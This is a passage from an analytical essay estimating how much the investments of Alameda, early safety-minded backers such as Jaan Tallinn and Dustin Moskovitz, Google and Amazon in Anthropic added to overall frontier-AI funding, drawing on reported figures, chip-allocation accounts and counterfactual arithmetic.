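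The other backers of Series B supplied only about $80 million. Apart from Bankman-Fried, SiliconANGLE named Ellison, Nishad Singh, Jim McClave, Jaan Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Singh was FTX's director of engineering, so some of the $80 million also came from inside the group. None of the named backers was a conventional venture firm.

The absence of venture firms does not prove that they would have refused to invest. Anthropic may have preferred investors who shared its concerns about AI, and after Alameda signed its contract in October 2021, Anthropic had little need to look for others. If Alameda had refused then, Anthropic would have had about six months to find replacements, and technology investors were still spending freely for part of that time. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, so a cloud company might have invested a similar sum in Anthropic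 in return for a close partnership.

On the evidence of the other rounds, Anthropic could probably have raised between $100 million and $250 million, enough to continue on a smaller scale. Take $200 million as an example, and assume it would have come from outside frontier AI. With a displacement share of 5%, the net addition is:

**500 × (1 − 0.05) − 200 = $275 million**

The result would be higher if the replacement investors would otherwise have backed Cohere or Inflection. Alameda's money would then have left them free to fund those rivals, so frontier AI would not have lost the $200 million. The result would fall to about zero only if Anthropic could have raised nearly all of the $200 million from outside the field. A cloud company is the most likely source of that much money, but it might have cut its own AI spending to fund the investment.

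### Why the 2024 sale gave Anthropic nothing

FTX and Alameda filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and the estate began selling their assets to repay creditors. By January 2024 it owned 7.84% of Anthropic. Unchained reported that the estate wanted to sell quickly, while AI was popular and before new share issues diluted its stake further.

In March 2024 the estate agreed to sell about two-thirds of its Anthropic shares for $884 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, an arm of Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala. It agreed to pay $500 million for a little over a third of the estate's whole stake. Alameda had paid the same amount for all of it. The trading firm Jane Street bought $100 million of shares, funds run by Fidelity bought $45 million, and the Ford Foundation bought $5 million.

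The estate later sold the remaining 15 million shares for about $452 million, with the venture fund G Squared as the largest buyer, according to Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale*. The two sales brought in about $1.3 billion, or 2.7 times the original investment.

Both were secondary sales, so the buyers paid Clifton Bay and Anthropic had no claim on the profit.

The FTX estate's sale of its Anthropic shares may have left slightly less money for frontier AI. Investors paid $1.336 billion for 7.84% of the company, which valued it at about $17 billion, close to the valuation at which it had just sold new shares in Series D. An investor who wanted a stake could have bought new shares, as Gulf funds did in later rounds, and the money would have paid for compute. Investors who bought from the estate sent their money to FTX's creditors instead. Blockworks reported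 that the estate expected to repay customers in full, partly because of the Anthropic sale.

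## What would the first safety-minded investors have done with their money?

Anthropic raised its first $124 million in May 2021, about four months before Alameda signed its contract. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and Anthropic named four other investors: Dustin Moskovitz, James McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt. Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Center invested because they were worried about advanced AI. Schmidt probably did not, and McClave's reasons are unclear. Very little of the $124 million would otherwise have gone to a rival developer. It is less clear whether venture firms would have replaced these investors, because two of Anthropic's early investors give conflicting accounts.

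### Tallinn's record

Tallinn became worried about AI in 2009 after a four-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI. He then put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", so that AI companies would have owners who pressed for safety. The start-ups included DeepMind, where he was an early backer and board member before Google bought it in 2014.

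By 2021 Tallinn had few other frontier developers to choose from. DeepMind belonged to Google, so its shares weren't for sale. Tallinn had offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI and had met regularly with Dario Amodei and others there, but never funded it. If Anthropic had refused the investment, Tallinn would more likely have backed small start-ups, made grants or kept the money. Tallinn's start-up investments averaged about $1 million each, so it would have taken dozens of them to match what the lead investor in a $124 million round might provide.

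Some of the money could have gone to grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes part of Tallinn's giving, listed grants of $16 million for 2022 and $41 million for 2024. Tallinn has said that this list leaves out about half of the total, and that the amount available depends on cryptocurrency prices and how much wealth can be turned into cash. Money not invested in Anthropic would have increased the amount available.

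Tallinn had doubts about Anthropic from the start. In 2023 he told Semafor that "it's great to have this safety-focused thing" but also that "this is proliferation", because another developer might increase competition and speed up AI. This worry seems to conflict with the strategy of displacing money from careless investors, which assumes that the company will get funded anyway, unless the founders rather than their investors decided whether Anthropic would exist.

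Accounts differ on who approached whom first. Semafor reported that Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard of the plan to leave OpenAI. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reports that Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn, among others.

### Moskovitz and the 2017 grant to OpenAI

Moskovitz, unlike Tallinn, had already given money to OpenAI. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 to give away his Facebook fortune. Most of its AI giving went through Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since November 2025), a grantmaker they founded with Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from then until 2021, according to Fortune (2025). Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, also advised Moskovitz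 to invest in Anthropic.

A second grant of that kind was unlikely in 2021. OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017, and Moskovitz fell out with its leaders as it became more of a business, according to a New York Times article quoted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). By 2021 OpenAI also had $1 billion from Microsoft and needed a donor much less.

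Without Anthropic, some of Moskovitz's investment might have gone to safety research, but most of it would probably have stayed in whatever he already owned. Figures in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* imply that he was worth about $10 billion in early 2026, and the entire Series A was little more than 1% of that. If Open Philanthropy had found more safety projects it wanted to support in 2021, he could have paid for them and still bought the Anthropic shares.

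### The other three

The Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Polaris Ventures, is a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of new technology. Its alternatives to investing in Anthropic were making grants and keeping the money in its reserves.

Schmidt looks more like an ordinary technology investor with a strong interest in AI. He had been Google's chief executive, led US government commissions on AI and defence, and later backed companies developing military drones. That makes him the most likely of the five to have invested in another AI company instead, although few independent frontier developers were selling shares in spring 2021.

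AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) describes McClave only as being from a company called Infotech. He invested again in Series B, which may mean that he shared the other backers' concerns or just that he liked Anthropic's prospects.

Anthropic did not announce how much each investor put in, so any estimate of the share of the round that would otherwise have gone to a rival is a rough guess. If Schmidt and McClave supplied a third of the round and would have put a fifth of that money into a rival, the share would be about 7%.

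### Would venture firms have paid instead?

In an online discussion in 2025, Tallinn wrote that Anthropic's founders would have found it no harder to set up the company or raise the same amount without investors like him, and might even have got a better valuation. He argued that prominent AI founders raise money easily, and that venture firms had funded several other companies started by former OpenAI staff. He thought the founders chose safety-minded investors because they did not want venture capital's profit motive to shape their early strategy.

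Anj Midha, another early investor, remembers it very differently. 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), the page for a podcast interview, says 21 of 22 venture firms turned Anthropic down. According to Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, a summary of the interview, Midha introduced the founders to these firms, and most of them asked what GPT-3 was. GPT-3 was the OpenAI language model that had made several of the founders known in their field. The summary also says the founders had hoped to raise $500 million and cut their target to $100 million. The summary is a weak source, because it credits Bankman-Fried and Amazon with helping to close the round, and neither took part in the round.

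Both men have a reason to remember events as they do. Tallinn bears less responsibility for Anthropic if others would have funded it anyway, while Midha looks more perceptive if almost nobody else would have. Their accounts also conflict, since founders who wanted to keep venture capital at a distance would not normally pitch to 22 firms. They may have done so because they wanted $500 million, which was more than the safety-minded investors could provide.

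Other investors' behavior at the time gives each man some support. Waters and Kruppa (2021), in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, called the $124 million a record, so there was little precedent for a venture firm investing that much. Anthropic named no venture firm among its backers that year. But start-ups are turned down by most of the firms they approach, and a round needs only one firm to lead it. By April 2022 Cohere and Adept had also found backers for large rounds. Tallinn's claim therefore seems truer of 2022 than of early 2021, when many investors did not yet know what a large language model was.

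A reasonable guess is that Anthropic could have raised about as much as Adept's $65 million, perhaps after some delay. If venture firms had supplied $60 million from outside frontier AI, and the displacement share was 7%, the net addition would be:

**124 × (1 − 0.07) − 60 = $55 million**

The result is −$9 million if Tallinn is right and venture firms would have supplied the full $124 million, or $115 million if they would have supplied nothing.

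The safety-minded investors may also have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff in a way that venture firms could not. Tallinn thinks this is plausible, though unclear. Many of the researchers Anthropic wanted were also concerned about safety, and some might have hesitated to join a company funded only by people looking for a profit.

### If every investor reasons the same way

Even if Tallinn is right about the venture firms, his argument has a weakness. Suppose a company needs $120 million and four investors are each willing to invest $40 million. Each can truthfully say that their own investment makes no difference because the other three would be enough. Yet if all four refused, the company would get nothing.

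Tallinn accepted in the 2025 discussion that this is a fair criticism under functional decision theory, in which a person should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. An investor who thinks "someone else would fund it" would then have to ask what happens when all similar investors think so. Tallinn noted that his own policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety resembled the policies of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded.

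The computer scientist Wei Dai, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, doubted that the theory applies to people, because investors differ in their tolerance for risk, their moral views and their estimates of the danger. The group whose decisions are correlated with one's own might therefore contain little more than exact copies of oneself. Someone else in the discussion added that a person who refuses to invest only because of this theory can't influence investors who have never accepted it. A third participant disagreed with Dai and suggested that investors who reason somewhat alike could be somewhat linked.

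Dai had refused to invest because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk. He also feared that owning shares would bias his judgment.

How much the objection matters depends on who would have replaced a safety-minded investor who declined. A venture firm that had never heard of GPT-3 was not reasoning like Tallinn, so its decision was not linked to his. If such firms were ready to invest, Anthropic would not have been stopped even if every safety-minded investor had refused. But if Midha is right that nearly all of these firms had said no, the safety-minded investors would mostly have replaced one another, and by all refusing they could have delayed the company or made it much smaller.

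There were only a few safety-minded investors at first, so they could have agreed on a common position by phone, without a theory of linked decisions. Tallinn discussed the investment at the time with Yudkowsky and Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares. The conversation gave him pause, but he invested, and he wrote in 2025 that a world in which he had declined did not look obviously better to him.

### Investing in order to give later

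Tallinn's other defence is that the profits can pay for safety work. His giving grows with his wealth, and a stake in an AI company gains most if AI advances quickly, so he would have the most to give when he thinks safety work will be needed most. Forbes.kz reported that the Anthropic stake made Tallinn a billionaire, and Moskovitz's stake is worth billions, according to the New York Times article.

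Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling them, according to a spokesman quoted in the article. The spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot tell whether it will sell the shares or spend the money on AI safety. Moskovitz told the newspaper that the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

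His criticism is some evidence against the fear that owning shares keeps investors quiet. Tallinn has been equally outspoken. In 2023 he complained that Anthropic had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research, and in December 2026 he told the BBC that AI training should stop (Dina 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*).

The recipients may be under more pressure than the donors. Transformer reported fears that money from Anthropic shares will go more to groups whose work suits the company than to groups that want to halt AI development. Some groups that check AI companies refuse such money. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. An outside shareholder like Tallinn would not normally fall into any of these categories, so he could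 use his gains to fund organisations that refuse money from Anthropic's executives.

All this giving depends on when the owners can sell. Tallinn admitted in 2025, before the stock market listing, that his policy works badly if powerful AI arrives very soon. The listing has only partly solved this problem. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Early investors may face different dates.

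Tallinn now expects human extinction "in the next few years" if people lose control of AI. On that forecast, safety research funded in 2021 would have had about six more years to produce results than research funded by selling shares in 2027.

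## Would Google have spent the money on its own models?

Unlike Anthropic's earlier backers, Google was building competing models. Its investments in Anthropic before 2026 are unlikely to have reduced Gemini's funding dollar for dollar, because Alphabet, Google's parent company, had tens of billions of dollars left each year after paying for its data centres. Some of Anthropic's defenders argue that every dollar Google invested was a dollar less for Gemini, which is more plausible for 2026, when Alphabet borrowed heavily and sold new shares. But by then Google's researchers seem to have been shorter of chips than of money, and Anthropic was buying the same chips.

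### From $300 million to a promise of $40 billion

Google's first investment in Anthropic was $300 million for a stake of about 10%. Tech Newsday's *Google to invest up to $40B in Anthropic* (2026) dates this to 2023, while Jackson's *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks* (2024) dates it to late 2022. The two companies were dealing with each other by October 2022, when they signed the first version of an agreement about Google's rights, according to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's decision, *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024).

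Google approached Anthropic before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and the race to build chatbots began. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepMind had its own chatbot a year before ChatGPT, but Google would not release it for fear of disrupting its main business. Caution was holding back Google's language models at the time, and another $300 million would not have changed that.

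In October 2023 Google promised up to $2 billion more, with $500 million up front, according to Sharecast's *UK competition regulator drops probe into Google's Anthropic investment*. Its total had reached about $3 billion by February 2025. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Google agreed to pay $10 billion in cash and another $30 billion if Anthropic hit performance targets. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out the revenue targets in the contracts it published, so outsiders can't judge how likely Google is to owe the rest.

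EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reported that Google's $10 billion purchase at Anthropic's stock market listing covered some of what Google had already committed. But Cape Fear Advisors found that Google was also exercising an option in full, at the same $83 a share that the public paid. Alphabet had spent more cash than its businesses brought in during the previous two quarters. Its managers evidently did not think money was too scarce for the purchase, although they may have expected Anthropic to meet its targets, which would have made the payment due soon anyway.

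### What the investments cost Alphabet

The most useful comparison is with free cash flow, the cash a company's operations bring in minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. Alphabet buys shares in other companies with what is left.

Google's 2023 investments in Anthropic, an initial $300 million and another $500 million in October, came to about one day of Alphabet's revenue, which the CMA put at £243 billion (roughly $307 billion) for the year. The table compares later payments with Alphabet's spending. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are sums of quarterly numbers from Belcourt, a site that tabulates company accounts, and most of those for 2026 come from Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

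| Period | Paid to Anthropic ($ billion) | Alphabet's capital spending ($ billion) | Alphabet's free cash flow ($ billion) | Payment as a share of capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 | About 2.2 | 144 | 146 | 1.5% |
| January to September 2026 | 10 to 20 | 132 | −5 | 8 to 15% |
| October to December 2026 | 10 | 63 to 73 (planned) | Not yet known | 14 to 16% |

The range for early 2026 reflects the doubt about whether Google's money in Series H was the same $10 billion it promised in April.

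Alphabet could easily have paid for both Gemini and Anthropic before 2026. In September 2025 it held $98.5 billion in cash and securities, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Alphabet Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call* (2025), and it was still buying back shares. A company does not normally return cash to shareholders while it has AI projects it wants to fund but can't afford. If Anthropic had refused Google's money in those years, most of it would have gone into buybacks or stayed in the bank.

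Alphabet's finances changed in 2026, when its free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter for the first time since 2004, as Techzine's *Google prioritizes AGI over cloud customers* reported. Its debt had grown from about $16 billion to about $100 billion in a year, and in June it raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, according to Gerut's *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026). It bought back no shares in the third quarter. Any further investment in Anthropic now meant borrowing more, selling more shares or drawing down savings.

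Alphabet's investment in Anthropic would leave less money for Gemini only if Alphabet had a limit on how much it would raise. Otherwise, it could raise money for both. There are signs of such a limit. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, told investors in July that the company wanted to keep a healthy balance sheet and had no plans for another large share sale. In October, Alphabet's share price dropped more than 11% after it reported its results, and one analyst quoted by Gerut blamed its use of shareholders' money to pay for AI.

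Yet Alphabet kept raising its own budget. Around the time of the April deal, in which it promised Anthropic up to $40 billion, it planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. By July it had raised that plan by about $20 billion, to between $195 billion and $205 billion. It might have added more without the promise to Anthropic, but in July suppliers were struggling to deliver what it had already ordered. Techzine reported that Google would rent capacity from other companies until its own systems were ready.

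### Who gets Google's chips

Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). It uses them to train and run Gemini, rents them to cloud customers and has begun selling them as complete systems. Anthropic, one of the largest outside users, announced in October 2025 that it planned to use up to one million TPUs.

In spring 2026 Bloomberg reported that Google's researchers, including some at Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, were competing for computing power that Google was also selling to Anthropic and Meta. Google did not dispute the report, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* (2026). ARPU, a technology publication, reports that Google had paused some internal research, and that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, spends an hour each week reviewing which teams use which chips. His involvement suggests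 that more money could not quickly solve the problem.

Pichai was more reassuring on Alphabet's July earnings call (Alphabet, 2026). When an analyst asked how Google divides its TPUs, he said that Google first sets aside what it needs to compete at the frontier, and that the rest goes to its other products and to cloud customers. In October he repeated that Google DeepMind's frontier research comes first, even though this can limit cloud sales in the short term, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026).

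Kan and colleagues, who analyse the chip industry for paying clients, came to the opposite conclusion in August. They estimated that Google was selling Anthropic more than 20% of the TPUs due to ship between July 2026 and the end of 2027, not counting the hundreds of thousands it already rented to the company. They argued that Google's cloud division had won the internal competition for chips, and that Google had signed long contracts that prevented it from taking the chips back for Gemini. Several of Google's best-known AI researchers had just left, and Kan and colleagues put Gemini's chances of leading the field again at zero.

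Their forecast was wrong. By late October Gemini 4 was among the strongest models available, which would be surprising if Google had left it short of chips. Their estimate of the sales to Anthropic may still be about right, because it doesn't depend on the forecast. Pichai had a strong incentive to tell investors that the sales didn't threaten Gemini. The accounts are consistent if Google gave its largest training runs all the chips they needed and made smaller experiments wait. Anthropic's orders would then have displaced some of Google's research but left Gemini competitive.

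It is difficult to say how much of Google's own research these chips would otherwise have supported. Google plans its data centres two or three years ahead, and it may have ordered some of the chips only because Anthropic had agreed to buy them. Others would have gone to Meta or to ordinary cloud customers. If a quarter of Anthropic's 20% share of Google's TPU output had gone to Gemini instead, Gemini would have gained about 5% of the total output.

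The queue for chips inside Google also comes from Anthropic's chip purchases, which are separate from Google's purchases of Anthropic shares. When Anthropic announced the October 2025 chip deal, it announced no new investment from Google. If Anthropic had turned down Google's $10 billion in April 2026 and raised the money elsewhere, it would still have wanted TPUs and could have paid for them. So the queue is better evidence about a world without Anthropic than about one in which Anthropic had different shareholders.

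Staff departures may also have limited Google in a way that money could not easily fix. The Next Web linked some of the departures to the difficulty of getting chips, and Kan and colleagues blamed a slow and timid culture. Another $10 billion could have paid for higher salaries and rented chips, but Google was already renting chips and still didn't have enough.

### What Google wanted from Anthropic

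Google's reasons for investing help to show what else it might have bought.

| Reason | What Google gained | Likely alternative | Frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | A very large customer, and Claude to sell to its own cloud customers | Another large AI customer, or more sales of Gemini | Mostly |
| Proof of its chips | A leading developer that uses TPUs | Cheaper chips for another developer, such as Meta | Yes |
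| Financial return | Shares that could rise in value | Other start-ups, securities or buybacks | Mostly not |
| A hedge | A profit if Claude beats Gemini | Shares in another leading developer | Yes |

There is good evidence for the two commercial reasons. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in the third quarter of 2026 and that sales of TPU systems contributed meaningfully. When Anthropic expanded its use of TPUs in 2025, the head of Google Cloud, Thomas Kurian, cited the decision as evidence of the chips' value for money in Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*. Asked why he sold compute to a competitor of Gemini, Kurian answered that Google is a "platform company".

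At the listing price, Google's 13.4% of Anthropic was worth about $147 billion. Nobody could have counted on a return that large in 2022, but an investor who pays $300 million for a tenth of a start-up usually hopes for something like it.

The hedging motive is harder to document, because Google would not want to say publicly that Gemini might lose to competitors. If hedging was an important reason for the investment, spending more on Gemini would have been a poor substitute, because it would not have protected Google if Gemini failed. Google would instead have looked for a stake in another strong developer, but there were few in 2023, and OpenAI already had Microsoft as a backer.

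Of the four reasons, only cloud revenue makes Gemini a natural alternative, and only in part. The terms Google accepted also suggest that it was not treating Anthropic as an extension of its own AI work. The CMA found that Google had non-voting shares and no seat on the board. Google could advise Anthropic's managers on important business matters, but other investors had the same or similar rights. The CMA also read many internal documents and found that the companies' contacts were mostly technical.

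### Could Anthropic have managed without Google?

The US government's search monopoly case against Google nearly answered this question. In November 2024, the Justice Department demanded that Google give up its stakes in possible search rivals, including makers of AI products that answer questions. People familiar with the department's thinking said this covered Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore.

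Anthropic objected in February 2025, telling the court that ending the relationship "would harm both Anthropic and competition more generally", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Tries to Halt Government's Plans for Google*. It reasonably feared that a rapid sale of Google's stake would hurt its fundraising. At the $61.5 billion valuation of the March 2025 round, Google's 10% to 14% stake was worth between $6 billion and $9 billion, while the round raised $3.5 billion. Investors who bought Google's Anthropic shares would have had less money for new ones.

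The court never examined this claim closely. Anthropic wanted to submit sworn testimony from Tom Brown, one of its founders, but the Justice Department opposed it, MediaPost reported in *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle*. In April, Judge Amit Mehta turned down Anthropic's request to take part, according to Perlman (2025), in *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix*.

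By then the department had dropped its demand for a sale and was asking only that Google give notice before making AI deals. Google had argued that national security required it to keep the investments, according to Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments* (2025). Anthropic opposed the notice requirement too. According to Godoy's *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment* (2025), Anthropic wrote in a brief filed in May that the requirement was a "significant disincentive" that would probably stop Google from investing in smaller AI companies. Anthropic argued that without Google's investments, only the largest technology companies would remain at the frontier.

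Anthropic's fundraising is evidence against that last claim. The March 2025 round closed the same month the department dropped its demand, so investors must have negotiated much of it while Google still faced a forced sale. They still invested $3.5 billion, more than Google had over the previous two years or so. They may have expected the demand to fail, but a company that depended on Google would have struggled to raise that much from others then.

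The CMA had reached a similar view four months earlier, when it decided that Google did not have enough influence over Anthropic for their partnership to count as a merger. This was partly because Anthropic kept raising money from a range of investors. Anthropic also used Amazon as its main cloud supplier and sold Claude through several channels. The CMA was judging whether Google could control Anthropic's decisions, not whether Anthropic could have grown as fast without Google. Still, a company with several willing funders is in a good position to replace one of them.

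Google's first investment was probably the hardest to replace. In October 2022 Anthropic had no product on sale, and FTX, whose sister firm had supplied most of its money, was about to collapse. ChatGPT soon made investors keener, and Spark Capital led a $450 million round the following May. Suppose other investors would have supplied half of Google's $300 million from outside frontier AI, and that 5% of Google's money would otherwise have gone to frontier work. The net addition would be:

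**300 × (1 − 0.05) − 150 = $135 million**

The displacement share was probably higher in April 2026. Say there was a one in four chance that Alphabet had reached the limit of what it was willing to raise, so that it would have spent the $10 billion on its own equipment, and that half of that equipment would have served frontier models. That gives 12.5%. The chance that Google would have backed another developer might bring the total to 20%. Other investors were offering Anthropic money at more than twice the valuation Google paid, so Anthropic could have replaced the whole sum. If the replacement had come entirely from outside frontier AI, the net addition would be:

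**10 × (1 − 0.2) − 10 = −$2 billion**

The result is zero if a fifth of the other investors' money would also have gone to frontier AI. Either way, Google's cash added little to the total in 2026 if Google would have kept selling chips to a company that had refused its money.

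## Would Amazon have spent the money on Nova or on another lab?

When Amazon first invested in Anthropic, its language models were weaker than Google's, so it had more reason to spend on catching up. It tried to do so while it was funding Anthropic, but its in-house programme seems to have lacked researchers and chips more than cash. Amazon was also talking to OpenAI in 2023, but OpenAI was largely closed to it until October 2025. Most of Amazon's early investment in Anthropic would therefore probably not have gone to other frontier AI work.

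### Payments to Anthropic and work on Amazon's own models

Amazon invested its first $4 billion in Anthropic in two parts, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). The table lists the payments alongside the history of Amazon's own models.

| Date | Money for Anthropic | Amazon's own models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $1.25 billion paid | Titan, a family of smaller models, already exists |
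| November 2023 | | Reuters reports a much larger model called Olympus |
| March 2024 | $2.75 billion paid | |
| June 2024 | | Amazon hires the founders of Adept |
| November and December 2024 | Another $4 billion promised | Amazon launches Nova and sets up its AGI Lab |
| December 2025 | Last of the first $8 billion paid by now | Nova 2 appears and the group gets new leaders |
| April to June 2026 | $10 billion paid, $15 billion still available | |
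| July 2026 | | Amazon cuts jobs, closes the AGI Lab and winds down most Nova models |
| December 2026 | | Amazon releases Ergo |

Reports that Amazon was training a model codenamed Olympus came about six weeks after its first Anthropic deal. *Amazon dedicates team to train ambitious AI model codenamed 'Olympus'* (Hu, 2023) cited two people who said the model had 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly had 1 trillion. Rohit Prasad, who had run Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, led the work and brought together researchers from across the company.

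In June 2024 Amazon hired David Luan and other founders of Adept and licensed some of the start-up's technology. Prasad told staff the hires would help Amazon's "quest to achieving AGI", according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Luan later ran the AGI Lab in San Francisco.

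Amazon launched the Nova models for text, images and video in December 2024, within weeks of promising Anthropic its second $4 billion. A year later it added four Nova 2 models and a service that lets companies train their own versions (Amazon, 2025). Andy Jassy, the chief executive, wrote in a staff memo published by Amazon that Prasad's group had built twelve models by then. He also announced that Prasad was leaving and that Peter DeSantis, who managed Amazon's chip designers, would take over the models as well.

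DeSantis cut back the Nova programme. The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* reports that Amazon stopped developing its largest Nova model and its image and video generators, and moved staff and scarce compute to a single new model. Pieter Abbeel, who joined Amazon when it took over the robotics start-up Covariant in 2024, led work on the new model. Amazon denied that it was retreating and said AI models remained one of its most important projects.

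The result was Ergo, an open-weights model, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Its test scores were mixed (Amazon, 2026). On DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, Ergo scored 74.2%, against 75.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, it scored 20.5%, against 72.6% for Fable 5.2 and 44.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The internal test is probably a better guide to how Ergo handles unfamiliar work, because Amazon kept those tasks out of its training data. Ergo beat every other open-weights model on that test, a respectable result for a company that had made little impression with Nova.

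Amazon's in-house effort, measured by its staff and number of models, grew from 2023 to 2025 and shrank in 2026. Amazon does not publish the programme's budget, and it may have spent more on Ergo than on all the models it dropped.

### Was money what Nova lacked?

Up to 2025, Amazon expanded its own programme while paying Anthropic $8 billion, so that money probably didn't come out of Nova's budget. The 2026 cuts are more consistent with Amazon taking money from Nova to fund Anthropic, because they came within three months of the two largest payments. But in the same month as the cuts, Amazon raised its planned capital spending for the year by about $20 billion, twice what it had just paid Anthropic.

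Amazon has raised its planned spending to $220 billion, compared with $128 billion in 2025, according to D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. The total includes robots and satellites, but most of it is for AI data centres. Amazon could therefore have paid for a larger Nova programme if its managers had thought it worthwhile.

Money did become tighter in 2026. Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion over the year to September, and its shares fell 7% on the day it reported this. But it had about $105 billion in cash at the end of March (Amazon, 2026), and *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Jassy told investors in October to expect "meaningfully more" capital spending in 2027. Amazon may have a spending limit, but it does not seem to have reached it.

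Researchers were harder to get. Circlo, a weak source that relies on figures from the pay-comparison site Levels.fyi, reports that Amazon paid engineers and research scientists less than Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did. With another $8 billion, Amazon could have paid more. It could also have bought more start-ups for their staff, though its two earlier attempts had mixed results. Luan left in February 2026, twenty months after the Adept deal, and that summer Amazon closed the lab he had founded. Abbeel, who joined through the other deal, stayed and produced Ergo.

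Nova may also have been short of chips. Jassy said in October 2026 that customers were taking capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it, so every chip reserved for Nova was one Amazon could have rented out. Anthropic was among the largest of those customers, and its orders may well have held Nova back. But as with Google's chips, Anthropic would have wanted the capacity whoever owned its shares.

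### Building and partnering at once

Amazon's executives have never presented partnership as a replacement for building their own models. When Nova appeared, a reporter asked Prasad why Amazon had not asked Anthropic to make the new models. Prasad answered that Anthropic did not meet some urgent needs of Amazon's own businesses, such as generating video for advertisements (Goldman, 2024, *Amazon’s new Nova models are part of its master plan*). This can't be the whole explanation, because Nova also included text models that competed with Claude, and Amazon gave up its video generator less than two years later.

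Goldman offers two further reasons. Amazon did not want to depend on Anthropic or any other supplier, and it wanted a cheap model to sell to customers of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). If the first reason mattered, the partnership made Amazon more eager to build its own models, because a company worries more about depending on a supplier once it has one.

Jassy usually explains the strategy by saying that no single tool will "rule the world". AWS sells access to many developers' models through its Bedrock service, much as it sells several kinds of database. In October 2026 Jassy predicted that within two or three years six to eight models would each be able to handle at least 95% of customers' work, and that most customers would use several of them. On this view, Amazon wants to sell Claude, OpenAI's models and its own alongside each other.

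Still, the partnership gave Amazon some of what a better Nova would have provided. The CMA found that Amazon's developers could use Claude in products across the company. OpenAI later agreed to make customised models for Amazon's consumer products, which would supplement Nova. Without Anthropic or OpenAI, Amazon would have had to rely on its own models for Alexa and its shops, and might have been more reluctant to close so much of the Nova programme in 2026. This is a reason to think that Nova would have been larger in a world without Anthropic. It is only a weak reason to think so if Anthropic had merely turned down Amazon's investment, because Amazon could still have paid to use Claude as an ordinary customer.

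In 2024 the CMA examined whether Amazon's partnership with Anthropic amounted to a merger. It decided on 27 September that the partnership met neither size test, because Anthropic's UK sales did not exceed £70 million and the CMA found no market in which the two companies together supplied a quarter or more of the UK's goods or services. The CMA therefore did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, a question it later had to decide for Google.

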